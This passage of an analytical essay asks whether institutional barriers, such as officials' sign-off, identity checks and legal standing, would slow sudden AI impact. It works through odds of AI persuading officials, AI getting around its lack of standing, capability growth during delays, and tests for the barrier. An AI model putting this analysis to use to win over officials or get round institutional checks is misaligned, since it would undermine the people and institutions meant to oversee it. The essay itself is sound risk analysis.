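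Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in their essay that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donations come closest to testing this, but many people willingly give a few pence to charity, which is a much smaller sacrifice than helping an AI to deceive one's employer.

The obvious reply to the study is that persuading individuals is not controlling institutions. A bank clerk who likes a customer still needs to see a passport. Suppose, generously to the AI, that officials were as easy to win over as the participants who had started out against a proposal. After talking to AI, 48% of those participants ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. If a decision needs three officials to agree independently, the AI gets its way

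0.48³ ≈ 11%

of the time, and a human persuader 1% to 4%. The extra signatures protect the institution well, although they widen the AI's advantage over a human persuader from at most twofold to at least about threefold. They protect the world less well. An AI that could try 20 such institutions would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the early failures didn't put the others on their guard.

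Institutions can also resist AI persuasion in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, usually through platforms that check who is using them, and they expect those checks to tighten. Bureaucratic slowness may help too, since an office that accepts only short letters and answers them a week later imposes tighter limits than the ones under which the AI lost its lead. Even an official who is persuaded still has to contend with colleagues, records and courts. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise forecasters who write as though advanced AI would simply dissolve human institutions, and on this evidence the criticism seems fair.

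But some institutions want to give AI access. Large companies have been using more agents because they find them useful, and they give each one the access it needs to files, accounts or customers. Better systems will presumably get more access for the same reason. People could keep letting AI do more in their name without any change in its legal status. AI seems more likely to get around its lack of standing this way than by persuasion.

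### A delay can make the first step larger

Suppose, though, that the barrier does hold for a time. Capability can keep growing behind it. If an AI system needs *W* months to obtain standing and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, then the system that first acts freely can handle tasks

2^(*W*/*d*)

times as long as today's.

| Wait for standing | Task length doubles every 4 months | Task length doubles every 2 months |
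|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If today's system can do one day's work unaided, then after a 12-month wait the first system allowed to act freely can do eight working days' worth. With the faster doubling, it can do 64 working days' worth, or about three months. The wait protects the outside world for a year but does not slow capability growth. This assumes that the laboratory loses none of the revenue or practice that earlier deployment would have brought. Losing either would make both figures smaller.

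How sudden this looks from outside depends on whether permission is given to each model separately or to AI systems in general. If every new model needs its own year of approval, the public sees the same steady progress as the laboratory, a year late. The first system to act freely is then today's, and there is no jump. There is a jump if permission comes for AI systems in general, for instance because a law changes or banks start to accept AI customers, since the newest model then gains access that no earlier model had. A jump also occurs if a system gets round the barrier. Widening access in small steps would avoid most of the jump. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a little more access each month would admit systems that handle tasks only about 19% longer each time.

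Slow diffusion is therefore weak evidence against sudden impact, because we should expect to see it now in either case. Suppose someone thinks gradual and sudden impact equally likely. If impact is going to be gradual, slow adoption today is very likely, say 90%. If it will one day be sudden, slow adoption today is still fairly likely, say 70%, since the barriers would not yet have given way. Seeing slow adoption then reduces the chance of sudden impact only from 50% to

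0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44%.

The percentages are made up, but any plausible ones give a small change. An average across all firms is also the wrong measure if a sudden impact would begin with a single laboratory, government or gang of hackers.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by testing the barrier as AI improves. Under controlled conditions, they could ask each new generation of models to obtain a bank account, a rented server and a hired worker without a sponsor. If the success rate stayed flat while the models became far more capable, that would be much stronger evidence that lack of standing remains a barrier. The time between a model's release and its first use in hospitals, banks and armies would also be informative, especially if it stopped shrinking.

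AI companies offer another test because they face the fewest barriers. They can use their best models on their own business the day training ends. If several did so for years without gaining unusual wealth or influence, that would suggest capability turns into power slowly even without barriers to access. So far they have moved much faster than everyone else. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of American firms using AI rose by a few percentage points.
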